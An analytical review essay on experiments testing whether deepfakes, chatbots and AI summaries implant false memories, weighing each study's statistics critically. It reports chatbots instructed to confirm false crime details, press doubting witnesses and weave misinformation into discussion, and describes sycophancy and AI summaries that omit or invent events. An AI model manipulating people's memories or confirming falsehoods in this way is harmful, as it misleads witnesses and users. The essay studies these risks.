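The MIT experiment had no text condition. To test whether a picture misleads people more than a sentence does, researchers have to present the same false claim and change only its form. A few experiments have done this with deepfakes, most of them led by Gillian Murphy of University College Cork, who also led the Irish repeat of the mall study. Like the *Slate* survey, these experiments used invented public events rather than details of something the participants had witnessed.

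*Deep Fakes and Memory Malleability* (Liv and Greenbaum, 2020), published before any of these results, argued that deepfakes could create false memories as well as convincing pictures of reality. Liv and Greenbaum were particularly worried about deepfakes that voters see when they are less alert than they are during an election campaign. Such a deepfake could leave a false memory that suits voters' political beliefs and comes back later, when it can influence what they do. *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) cites the paper for a stronger claim, that deepfakes are likely to be especially potent at distorting memory.

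Murphy and Flynn (2022), in *Deepfake false memories*, gave 682 people invented news stories as text alone, with a photograph, or with a deepfake video. Participants rated the videos as convincing, and some reported false memories after watching them. But across two experiments, the videos did not consistently produce more false memories than the other two formats. The result seems to have depended on the story. According to 1cademy's *Experiment 1 in "Deepfake False Memories" Results*, a set of study notes, a story about the film *The Shining* produced more false memories with a picture or a deepfake than as text alone, but a story about Barack Obama did not.

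### Film remakes that do not exist

For *Face/Off*, Murphy and her co-authors told 436 people, with an average age of 25, that the study was about opinions of recent film remakes. Each person read short descriptions of six remakes, four real and two invented, in random order, and also saw a clip for three of them. The invented remakes included a 2008 version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith and a 2012 version of *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. Their clips were deepfakes made by YouTube and Reddit users. Since everyone read the descriptions, the experiment measures what a deepfake adds to text.

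The table gives the share of people whose answers counted as a memory of each remake. The averages treat every film equally.

| Remake | Description only | Description and clip |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* (invented) | 70% | 75% |
| *Indiana Jones* (invented) | 44% | 42% |
| *The Matrix* (invented) | 45% | 39% |
| *The Shining* (invented) | 39% | 40% |
| **Average, invented** | **49.5%** | **49.0%** |
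| *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* (real) | 98% | 97% |
| *Tomb Raider* (real) | 64% | 74% |
| *Carrie* (real) | 55% | 61% |
| *Total Recall* (real) | 43% | 49% |
| **Average, real** | **65.0%** | **70.3%** |

None of the four differences for the invented films was statistically significant. That alone is weak evidence that the two formats had the same effect, because only about 110 people saw each invented film in each format, and a comparison of that size can easily miss a difference of 10 points. The averages for the two formats, which are more informative, are almost identical, and the deepfakes are unlikely to have added more than about 6 or 7 points.

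Murphy and colleagues counted people as remembering a remake if they said they had seen the whole film, had seen clips or trailers, or had never seen it but had heard of it. They left out anyone who was unsure. Someone who thinks they have heard of a Will Smith *Matrix* has a vague sense of familiarity, which is much weaker than a memory of seeing the film. The high rate for *Captain Marvel* may also partly reflect the real film, which came out only a year before the supposed remake. The paper's average of 49% is therefore a poor measure of how many people had a false memory in the strict sense.

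This problem affects the comparison between formats less, because the same loose standard applied to both. If anything, the standard favoured the deepfakes, since people who had just watched one could truthfully say they had seen a clip. But it could also hide a difference in the quality of the memories. If the deepfakes gave a few people vivid memories and the descriptions gave a few others a vague feeling of having heard of the film, the two formats would look the same in the table.

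Murphy and colleagues suggest that a video clip leaves people less to imagine than text does, as Garry and Wade had argued about the doctored balloon photograph. That could explain why text produced about as many false memories as video in this study, but the study did not measure how much participants imagined.

### Invented political scandals

In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) studied political deepfakes, a more serious subject than film remakes. They asked a first-year undergraduate to make the videos quickly with tools anyone can find online, then compared them with synthetic audio and with text in an experiment with 443 people. Yildirim describes the text as AI-generated, but the paper's abstract calls it only "simple text".

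Hedrih (2025) describes the procedure in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. The participants, who lived in Ireland and had an average age of 38, first saw a true story about the prime minister, Micheál Martin, visiting Gaza. They then saw an invented, damaging story about either Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, or Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, followed by a true story about the other politician. After each story, they said whether they remembered the event and whether they would vote for the politician.

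In Hedrih's account, 6% of people who read the invented story said they remembered the event, compared with 14% of those who got it as audio or as a cheaper video, and 25% of those who saw a higher-quality video made with a paid service. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the videos were not consistently more effective than text, although these figures seem to clearly favour deepfakes. Chance may explain part of this discrepancy. If equal numbers of people saw each of the four versions, there were about 110 in each group, and the gap between 6% and 14% is on the edge of statistical significance. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between 6% and 25%. Audio also did as well as the cheaper video, so seeing the politician seems to have added nothing to hearing them.

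The results for voting intention are just as uneven. According to the paper's abstract, the deepfakes reduced voting intention by up to 20% in some cases. Hedrih gives larger reductions for Harris, 23% after the paid-service video and 31% after the audio, perhaps because the two sources calculate the change differently. The stories about McDonald had no effect in any format.

A larger Cork study found almost no difference in false memories between deepfakes and text. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories* reported in August 2024 that the researchers showed more than 2,000 people a series of news stories, including a fake in which Harris, Martin or McDonald said something damaging about housing. People said they remembered the fake story 23% of the time when it was a deepfake and 22% of the time when it was text. If about half the sample saw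 each format, the true difference is probably no more than 5 points in either direction. Text lowered voting intention by 13%, compared with 4% for the deepfakes.

The story seems to matter more than the medium. The false-memory rate for text was 6% in one Irish political study and 22% in the other. In the film study it ranged from 39% to 70%, and adding a deepfake never changed the rate for a film by more than 6 points. A plausible claim about a familiar person or film may be so easy to accept that a video adds little. Still, the 25% rate for the paid-service video is the best sign so far that a deepfake can produce more false memories than text.

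### After the first viewing

Liv and Greenbaum were right that people can come away from a deepfake with a false memory, at least by the loose standards of these studies. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that deepfakes are especially potent. Their scenario of a memory that forms early and causes harm months later is still untested. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* reviews 22 papers published up to April 2024. Only two, the news-story and film experiments, were on memory, and none of the 22 followed people over a longer period. Murphy co-wrote the review, so the sceptical case depends heavily on a single group of researchers.

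The review raises the possibility of a sleeper effect, in which people forget their reasons for doubting a message sooner than they forget the message itself. A deepfake that looks suspicious today could then be more persuasive in a month. The 2025 political study followed up with 300 people, a week later according to Hedrih, and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. But the researchers had already told everyone which stories were false, so the follow-up shows that the explanation worked but doesn't show what happens to people who never get one.

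In *Deepfaking the Past* (2026), Soto-Sanfiel and Fu had 332 Americans either read a first-person account of the life of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie or watch a deepfake of the scientist telling it, then tested them immediately and again a week later. Both times, readers recalled more than viewers and thought the account more truthful. Belief declined in both groups, but faster among viewers, which is the opposite of a sleeper effect. *Resurrecting Historical Figures* reports a related experiment with 813 people, in which the same life story absorbed people more as text than as a deepfake.

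These two experiments measured how well people remembered the content of an account, not whether they formed false memories. They are relevant because people can't mistake a false detail for a real memory if they have forgotten the detail. But viewers knew that Einstein and Curie were dead, so they had an obvious reason to distrust the videos and would still have it a week later. A deepfake of a living politician would not give viewers that reason.

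### Would better deepfakes do more?

Most of these deepfakes were modest by current standards. Hobbyists made the ones in the film study, and participants who knew they were fake rated how convincing they were, from 50 out of 100 for *The Matrix* to 72 for *Indiana Jones*. Video models have improved a great deal since, and *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the MIT Media Lab, notes that they now produce footage that closely resembles real scenes. In a Utah Valley University study reported by TechBuzz News (2026), nearly 60% of people who watched a deepfake thought it was real. Only 16% identified it as fake, significantly fewer than in the university's 2024 study. The finding that deepfakes do no better than text could therefore be out of date.

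This objection has some support. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that distortions and deepfake artefacts, the small visual or audio flaws that the software leaves behind, can make a video less credible. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) report in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* that people found deepfakes harder to spot when the voice came from a state-of-the-art speech generator rather than an actor. In the 2025 political study, the better video had the highest rate of false memories, but this is only a hint, since the researchers set out to compare media and not levels of quality.

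The film study provides another way to estimate what a perfect deepfake would add, because its clips of real remakes had no flaws to notice. Those clips raised the average share of people who claimed to know the film from 65% to 70%. This increase may overstate the effect of a perfect deepfake, since a real clip can remind people of a film they have seen, which a deepfake of a nonexistent film cannot do.

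Realism made more difference once people were suspicious. After the memory questions, Murphy and colleagues revealed that some of the films might be invented and asked how likely each was to be real, from 0 to 100. Real films averaged 62 with text alone and 71 with a genuine clip, while deepfakes left the average for invented films almost unchanged, at 29 compared with 30 for text alone. People may have spotted flaws in the deepfakes, in which case flawless ones might have kept more of them convinced. They may also have recognised the real films from the clips, which would produce the same pattern.

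Other results suggest that quality is not the main limit. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, reports that deepfakes made with industry partners and a professional actor were only about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. Other teams have found deepfakes more credible than text, but none of this evidence measures memory. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that a deepfake still swayed people who believed a warning and knew the video was fake, much as Nash had found with obviously doctored photographs.

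Researchers should repeat the comparison with current models and vary the quality of the videos. Better deepfakes will probably have some advantage over text, particularly among people looking for signs of a fake. But the results for genuine clips give little reason to expect a large advantage for stories about films and public figures.

Videos of oneself could be different, because they show events people would expect to remember. OpenAI's Sora app, which the company shut down after about six months, let people put a realistic copy of themselves into any scene they could describe. Requarth (2026) interviewed one user who had made a video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, he briefly felt as if he had done it: "It felt like a memory, very faintly." Another user was most unsettled by videos set in a rough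 copy of her own apartment. Loftus told Requarth that people would easily reject a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison if they had never been there, so an ordinary scene at home may be more likely to create a false memory than a spectacular one. These are anecdotes from two people who knew they had made the videos, and nobody has tested whether writing and rereading a description of the same scene would have the same effect.

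## Chatbots that question witnesses or discuss an article

A chatbot can ask people about a false claim, respond to what they say and repeat the claim in new words, while a deepfake presents it the same way to every viewer. The team behind the MIT photograph experiment studied this in two other experiments, one with a chatbot that questions witnesses and one with a chatbot that discusses a news article. In both, people who talked to a misleading chatbot had about three times as many false memories as a control group.

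### An AI police interviewer

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 200 people online and showed them two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of an armed robbery at a supermarket. The participants then played a short game of Pac-Man as a filler task, after which the researchers randomly assigned 50 of them to each of four groups.

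The control group answered no questions before the memory test. The other three groups answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which included a false detail, a method Loftus had used in her traffic experiments. One question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Other questions mentioned a robber with a tattoo and a robber in a brown hoodie, neither of whom existed.

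One of these groups answered on an online form. Another typed its answers to a scripted chatbot that went straight from each answer to the next question. The last group talked to a chatbot that used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to comment on their answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

Chan and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to treat the five false details as true. When one participant answered yes to the security-camera question, the chatbot called the answer correct, mentioned the robbers' car again, said the camera had probably filmed it, and praised the participant's attention to detail. The chatbot also contradicted people who had doubts. When another participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match the records, that a tattoo might have been hard to notice, and that only a small percentage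 of people had seen it. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

After another filler task, everyone answered 25 questions, such as whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and the researchers counted any answer above 4 on a critical item as a false memory. Nearly everyone answered the same questions again a week later. The table gives the average number of false memories out of five.

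| Before the test | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions (control) | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Online form | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

On the immediate test, people who had talked to the generative chatbot had 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as people who had filled in the form. The difference was about 26 percentage points from the control group (plausible range 17 to 34) and about 15 from the form group (7 to 23). The control was neutral, so unlike in the photograph experiment, the gap between the chatbot and control groups does not include the benefit of a correct reminder.

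The 36.4% figure is a share of answers, calculated by dividing the average of 1.82 false memories per person by the five critical items. Chan and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of users and in another as a share of users' responses. Flam wrote that about a third of the participants who got misleading questions later recalled seeing the robbers arrive by car, but the figure covers all five details, and the rate for the car alone could be higher or lower. The share of people with at least one false memory must have been much larger. Judging from the averages and standard deviations, it was probably around 85% in the generative chatbot group and 35% in the control group.

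Chan and colleagues also report that the generative chatbot group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group, but their measure doesn't really support this. They subtracted 4 from each answer that counted as a false memory, which gives a score of 1, 2 or 3. The control group's average was 0.48 and the form group's was 0.84, and averages below 1 are possible only if they include zeros where people had no false memory. As may have happened in the photograph experiment, the zeros probably lowered the control average the most, so the comparison reflects both how many false memories people had and how sure they were of them.

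### What the feedback added

The scripted chatbot helps separate the effects of the misleading questions, the chat format and GPT-4's comments. Misleading questions on a form raised the rate of false memories by about 11 percentage points. Asking the same questions in a chat with a supposed police chatbot added another 5 points, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4's comments added nearly 10 more points.

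Those 10 points are the best estimate of what generative AI contributed, but the plausible range is about zero to 19. As in the photograph experiment, the researchers name a strict correction for multiple comparisons in their methods but a more lenient one in their results. The difference between the two chatbots is significant with the lenient correction (p = 0.04) but would not be with the strict one.

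Chan and colleagues attribute part of the chatbot's influence to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with what users believe. Sycophancy fits the exchange about the security camera but not the one about the tattoo, where a sycophantic chatbot would have accepted the participant's doubts. The generative chatbot behaved more like an interviewer who has settled on a false account and presses every witness to accept it. The experiment shows how such an interviewer can affect memory, but not how often an ordinary chatbot, without these instructions, would confirm a false detail.

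### One week later

The number of false memories in the generative chatbot group hardly changed over the week, and Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others. But the number rose in the other groups. The generative chatbot group was now 8 points above the form group, down from 15, and the difference was no longer statistically significant, with a plausible range from about −1 to 17. The generative chatbot group went from having 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group to 1.8 times as many, which was the only difference between groups that was still significant.

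The control group's false memories nearly doubled, although nobody had misled its members. The immediate test may have been responsible. All participants had to say whether they had seen a car, a tattoo and the other false details, so by the following week these details would have been familiar even to people who had encountered them nowhere else. Ordinary forgetting would also have made them harder to rule out. A control group that took only the later test would have shown how much of the increase came from the earlier one.

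The lasting 16-point gap between participants questioned by the generative chatbot and those not questioned still matters to an investigator. But there is only weak evidence that a chatbot does more lasting harm than a badly worded form.

### A chatbot that discusses an article

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) examines a more common use of chatbots, summarising or discussing something a person has read. Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The researchers had 180 people, with an average age of 35, read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short filler task, they randomly divided them into five groups of 36. Two groups read an honest or misleading summary of the article, two discussed the article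 with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the control group did neither. GPT-4o, a later model from OpenAI, produced both the summaries and the chatbot's messages.

The misleading chatbot worked its false claims into a discussion of true ones. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, a blog post about the experiment, reproduces a message about the article on shoplifting. The chatbot responded to the participant's mention of regulation by bringing up rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for funding surveillance. It then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. Someone who answered would be thinking about the consequences of the claim and might never consider whether it was true.

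Participants then judged whether 15 points had appeared in the original article, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". Ten were from the article and five were misinformation. A "yes" to a false point was either a source-monitoring error or a guess. Participants may have found the sources harder to tell apart than in the robbery experiment, because they read both the original and the false points as text on a screen.

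*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* reports that people who talked to the misleading chatbot formed false memories 2.92 times as often as people who only read the article. Without the rate for each group, this ratio does not show how many more false memories the chatbot group formed.

The misleading summary had much less effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was slight and not statistically significant. This doesn't show that misleading summaries are harmless, because an experiment with 36 people in each group would miss a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) nearly half the time.

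The same AI model wrote both the text and the chatbot's replies, although the MIT Media Lab describes the result as an advantage of chatbots over "traditional text-based misinformation delivery methods". The difference must therefore come from something about the conversation. A conversation probably also took longer than reading a summary and gave people more chances to encounter each false point.

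The misleading conversation also affected memory of true details. People who had it recognised fewer of the article's real points than any other group, and they were less confident of those points than people in the honest groups. Reminders must explain part of the gap between the misled and honest groups, but the control group got no reminder and still recognised more than the misled group. One possible reason is that some people noticed that the chatbot had said odd things and became unsure of everything they remembered. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence in true memories of the robbery was about the same in all four groups.

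The team's three experiments gave inconsistent results about who is most susceptible. Younger people gave more false answers in the photograph experiment, but age made no significant difference in the robbery experiment. According to the blog post, people with more education were slightly more susceptible to false memories of the article, but education made no significant difference in the other two experiments. In the robbery experiment, people with more false memories tended to have less experience of chatbots but more experience of AI. These two measures probably overlap heavily, and a regression can give such measures opposite effects that mean little on their own. People more interested in crime investigations also had more false memories. None of these findings is a good guide to who needs protection until another team replicates it.

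### Why a conversation might strengthen a false detail

The simplest explanation is repetition. People who filled in the form read about the robbers' car once, while those who agreed with the generative chatbot read about it again in its reply. Chan and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza as evidence that repetition increases false memories, perhaps more so when the context varies. A chatbot varies its wording automatically.

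Having to answer questions may also matter. A yes-or-no question about a camera near the car can lead people to picture the scene, with the car in it, before they reply. The misleading chatbot in the article experiment asked for opinions, which require more thought. People who form an opinion of a surveillance scheme add their own ideas to the false claim, much as people who read about an invented balloon ride had to imagine the scene. In the robbery experiment, though, answering can't explain the generative chatbot's larger effect, because people who used the form or the scripted chatbot answered the same questions.

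Confirmation is the explanation with the most direct support, and the evidence comes from research with human interviewers. In an experiment Zaragoza and others reported in 2001, people watched a film and then had to answer questions about things that had not happened in it, inventing answers if necessary. The interviewer confirmed some of the invented answers and responded neutrally to others. A week later, people were more likely to remember an invented answer as part of the film, and were more confident about it, if the interviewer had confirmed it.

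GPT-4 did something similar in the robbery experiment, except that Chan and colleagues supplied the false details, while Zaragoza's participants made up their own. The two experiments show that people can produce this kind of effect without AI, but not whether a person or a chatbot confirms more persuasively. In the robbery experiment, each confirming reply also repeated the false detail and often embellished it, so the results can't separate the effect of confirmation from that of repetition.

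### People and robots as sources

Ordinary conversation between witnesses can also create false memories, even if nobody sets out to mislead. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, showed the two people in each pair different versions of a video of a crime. Each version included details missing from the other, but the pairs believed they had watched the same video. Some pairs discussed the event before each person recalled it alone. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71% later reported details they had only heard about from their partner. Adults aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than those aged 18 to 30.

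That 71% is a share of people, so it can be compared with the rough estimate of 85% for the generative chatbot but not with the 36.4%. Even the comparison with the 85% is loose, because the witnesses in pairs had an honest partner and no leading questions, and they had to recall the details unprompted. The chatbot's witnesses only had to lean towards "yes", which about a third of the control group probably did at least once.

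A fairer comparison would have a person and a machine present the same misinformation. Researchers have done this with robots that followed scripts instead of generating their own replies. In *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers* (2013), Bethel, Eakin and colleagues showed 101 people slides of a theft. A person or a small humanoid robot then interviewed them, with or without misleading information. The human interviewers significantly impaired people's memory (d = 0.83), but the robot did not. According to Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013), the scripts were identical and the researchers had told the human interviewers to be as robotic as possible.

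The difference between the two kinds of interviewer is less certain than the paper's title suggests, and it falls just short of statistical significance. The published statistics imply a d of about 0.1 for the robot, with a plausible range from about −0.5 to 0.7.

Huang, Cheng and Rajaram (2023), in *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans*, found that a robot could mislead people as much as a human could. In two experiments with a total of 120 people, a social robot sometimes gave participants false information before testing which words they recognised. Participants falsely remembered 77% of the words involved. Isolated, neutral words are probably easier to confuse than events in a robbery, so this figure is weak evidence about witnesses. When the robot warned participants that it doubted particular words, they became more cautious in general but still accepted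 those words.

One suggested reason the robot in 2013 was harmless is that people were unfamiliar with robots and did not pick up on cues from them as they would from a person. If so, chatbots should mislead people who rarely use them less. Chan and colleagues found the reverse, although that result is shaky. Their scripted chatbot also produced significantly more false memories than no questioning, so a machine interviewer offers no general protection against them. A robot's appearance also seems to matter little. *Do not fear your robot overlords* describes two experiments in which people watched a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot's appearance, whether human, mechanical or somewhere in between, made no difference to how far the statement misled them.

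### Does AI amplify the effect?

The experiment by Chan and colleagues gives limited support to the word "amplifies" in the paper's title. A generative chatbot that confirmed false details produced more false memories than a form or a script that did not confirm them. The experiment did not include a human interviewer who gave the same confirmations, and the article experiment had no human partner either. On present evidence, the feedback could account for the whole difference, regardless of who gives it. In the robot experiments, where people and machines presented the same misinformation, the machine was at most as influential as the person.

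The researchers could have tested the feedback without hiring an interviewer. The five misleading questions called for a yes or a no, so about 15 prewritten replies to "yes", "no" and "not sure" would have covered almost every answer. If those replies had produced as many false memories as GPT-4's, the language model would have added nothing to the effect in this experiment. More false memories with GPT-4 would have been evidence that it helps to tailor a reply to what a person has just written.

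Loftus, who worked on both experiments, seems to regard the mechanism as old. She told The Atlantic, in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." According to the magazine, she also described slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question as one of the most powerful techniques for manipulating memory, whether a human or an AI uses it.

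Chatbots designed for a different task can also help witnesses. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, had a chatbot ask mock witnesses a short series of questions soon after the event. The witnesses remembered more in a later, in-depth interview with a person, probably because the early questions gave them practice recalling what they had seen. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* reports that children gave more detailed responses when a language model, rather than a person, supplied the opening questions meant to put them at ease. These children then answered a standard set of questions about the event more accurately.

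## AI summaries of a witnessed accident

AI systems can make mistakes even when nobody has arranged for them to mislead people, as researchers did in the chatbot experiments. For example, an AI may make a mistake when it summarises a video, and someone who saw the event may then read the summary. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) counted the mistakes that two commercial AI systems made when describing a filmed road accident, then tested whether a mistake in such a description changes what viewers remember. Mattea Sim and Tadayoshi Kohno work at Georgetown University and Yael Eiger at the University of Washington. They posted the paper on 23 September 2026.

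### What the summaries got wrong

The researchers used two 25-second animated clips made with the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In both, a red car approaches an intersection, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The only important difference is that one clip has a stop sign and the other a yield sign, as in the 1978 experiment by Loftus and her co-authors.

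SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a blog post that describes the paper in detail, names the two systems as OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each system summarised each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. The instructions were the same each time and asked for a factual and neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. According to Medical Insider's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), a Russian account of the study, the researchers had listed 19 central details in advance and checked each summary against them.

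| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Mistakes per summary | 7 to 21 |
| Central details left out, on average | 51.6% |
| Summaries that left out the collision | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Summaries with a central detail wrong | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Summaries with a less important detail wrong | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Summaries that added something not in the clip | 12 of 20 (60%) |

The average summary therefore left out about 10 of the 19 central details. Some summaries added pedestrians or vehicles, and others described erratic driving that the clip doesn't show. In one, the pedestrian shifted position slightly but never entered the road.

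Only one summary mentioned the collision, so each system omitted it at least nine times out of ten. The researchers' instructions may have contributed. A system that could not determine whether the car touched the pedestrian might leave the collision out if told not to speculate, and 300 words is a lot to write about 25 seconds of video. Many systems also analyse a sample of still frames instead of the whole video, so a brief impact can fall between two sampled frames.

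### How far the error counts generalise

When the paper appeared, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small, inexpensive model from an older series, and ChatGPT-5.5 was more capable but no longer the best available. The two clips are also nearly identical, so the 20 summaries in effect test two systems on one scene with one set of instructions. The researchers acknowledge that this limits how far the results generalise. The 95% figure is not an estimate of how often AI summaries in general miss the main event.

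Newer models still make mistakes with real footage. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, two other models from 2026 and a system of their own that combines several models. They used 27 publicly released recordings from British police body cameras, 118 minutes in all. Their system did best on five of six measures, but 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the footage, and it attributed 27.7% of the spoken lines to the wrong speaker.

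These recordings are not typical of police work either. Most came from news outlets, and they include an unusual number of serious incidents and edited clips, which may have made the task harder. But the models may have encountered the footage or news about it in training, which would have made it easier. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that AI models failed in one case out of four to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. Together, the two sets of results suggest that factual errors remain common in AI descriptions of police video, but not that current models would usually overlook something as important as a collision.

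### One false sign

The researchers recruited US adults for the memory experiment through the online platform Prolific. Reports give the sample size as either 331 or 328, and both are correct. According to Medical Insider, 360 people started, 331 finished both sessions, and 328 remained in the analysis after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

In the first session, participants watched one of the two clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions about the original clip. The critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

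The researchers chose one of the better summaries ChatGPT had written and edited the passages about the sign, partly by inserting sentences from other AI summaries. In the accurate version, the sign matched the clip. In the misleading version, people who had seen a stop sign read that the car had approached a yield sign, or the reverse. Because the researchers planted this error themselves, they could compare two groups who read almost the same text.

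Of the people who read the accurate summary, 83.6% identified the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one. This gap of 39 percentage points is close to the 34 points in the best-known 1978 result. If the two groups were about the same size, the true gap is probably between about 29 and 48 points.

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes this as halving recall accuracy, which treats 83.6% as how well people remembered the sign before they read anything. That figure is the score from a control condition with consistent information, and the experiment had no neutral control.

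The reasoning that McCloskey and Zaragoza applied to the older experiments gives a rough estimate of what a neutral control would have scored. Suppose that 28% of people remembered the sign and answered correctly whatever the summary said, 39% had no memory of it and chose the sign in the summary, and the other 33% guessed. Half of the guesses would be right, so the scores would be:

accurate summary: 28 + 39 + 16.5 = 83.5%

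misleading summary: 28 + 16.5 = 44.5%

These results almost exactly match what the researchers found. On the same assumptions, people who read nothing about the sign would have scored 28 + 36 = 64%. The false detail would account for about 19 of the 39 points and the correct reminder for about 20. Other assumptions would give a different split, but the example shows that the summary could have produced the whole result without damaging anyone's memory of the sign.

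SmarterArticles argues instead that people remembered the video but had replaced one detail with the version in the summary. Its evidence is that 96.6% of participants correctly remembered whether it was day or night, which the summary did not mention. Participants also averaged 91.4% on the 11 questions that were not about the sign. But the time of day is visible throughout the clip, while the sign is a small object at the side of the road. People can remember the scene well without having noticed the sign, as may have happened to up to half of the viewers in 1978.

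SmarterArticles also calls the misled group's accuracy worse than a coin toss. The figure is below 50%, but with about 164 people in the group, the shortfall could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the summary influenced people is the large gap between the groups.

### Telling people that AI wrote the summary

The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had, so they could test whether an AI label helps. The MIT photograph experiment could not test this.

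Among those who read the misleading summary, 46.3% of people told it came from AI chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of people told it came from a person. The difference is not statistically significant, but each group probably had only about 80 people, so the AI label could have raised accuracy by as much as 18 points or lowered it by as much as 12. The label probably did not remove most of the 39-point gap, but the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit. Neuroscience News therefore goes too far in concluding that knowing about the AI offered "zero cognitive defense".

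The label also gave people little reason to look for mistakes, since they may expect an AI summary to be at least as reliable as a transcriber's. The experiment had no condition in which people were warned that the summary contained errors.

Participants' trust in AI and use of chatbots made no significant difference to the effect of the misleading summary. This is weaker evidence than the result for the label, because detecting whether an effect varies between people takes a much larger sample than detecting the effect itself. Distrust of AI could also have protected only people who believed that AI had written the summary, about half of the misled group. Medical Insider rightly cautions that the result does not prove such attitudes never matter.

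ChatGPT wrote all the summaries, so the experiment tested the effect of beliefs about who wrote them, not differences between AI and human writing. A summary written by a person might be more or less persuasive because of its style or because it contained different mistakes.

### Omissions and false details

In the first part of the study, the most striking failures were omissions, particularly of the collision. In the second, the researchers tested a false statement about a road sign. In the first part, 65% of the summaries got at least one central detail wrong, and some of those errors could mislead a viewer in the same way as the false statement. But the published counts do not show how often a system confused the two signs, and they cannot show how many of the other errors a viewer would believe. They therefore do not establish SmarterArticles' claim that the first part showed errors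 exactly like the false statement about the sign to be routine.

A summary that omits the collision gives readers no alternative detail to remember, so on that point it works like a neutral account. The omission could still do harm if readers infer that there was no collision, but someone who watched a car knock a pedestrian down is unlikely to believe that a day later. A wrong traffic sign is easier to accept because many viewers have no clear memory of the real one to contradict the text.

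An obvious mistake in a summary might protect a witness, because people who notice that it missed the collision have good reason to doubt the rest. The participants in the memory experiment read an edited version of one of the better summaries, which probably gave them less reason for doubt. More accurate AI systems will make fewer mistakes, but readers may be more likely to believe the ones that remain, so the risk to memory may not fall in proportion. Nobody has tested this by placing the same false detail in a good summary and a poor one.

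Omissions matter more for readers who were not there. A supervisor or lawyer who reads only that a car turned at an intersection cannot know that it hit someone.

### Checking a police report from memory

Organisations that use AI summaries often rely on a person to correct them. Sim and colleagues argue that this safeguard can fail because the mistakes may distort that person's memory of the event. Police reports are a good example, since the officer who approves the report usually witnessed the event.

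Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, describe Draft One, an Axon tool that hundreds of US police departments use. It transcribes an officer's body-camera audio and writes a report, which the officer edits and approves. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

Australia's ABC News reported a serious mistake in one of the tool's drafts in October 2026. The draft said a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the recording the woman said there had been no threats. An officer testing the tool on a past case found the mistake by reviewing the footage.

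An officer who relied on memory might not have found the error. She would probably have corrected the draft if she clearly remembered the woman's answer, but if she had forgotten it, the draft would have supplied a plausible one, and she might later have remembered hearing about threats. Her testimony would then match the report, and a court could think each confirmed the other when both contained the same error. Fradella and White point out that police reports provide a baseline for assessing officers' testimony. Reports also guide charges and plea negotiations, and because nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, the report is often the main account of what happened.

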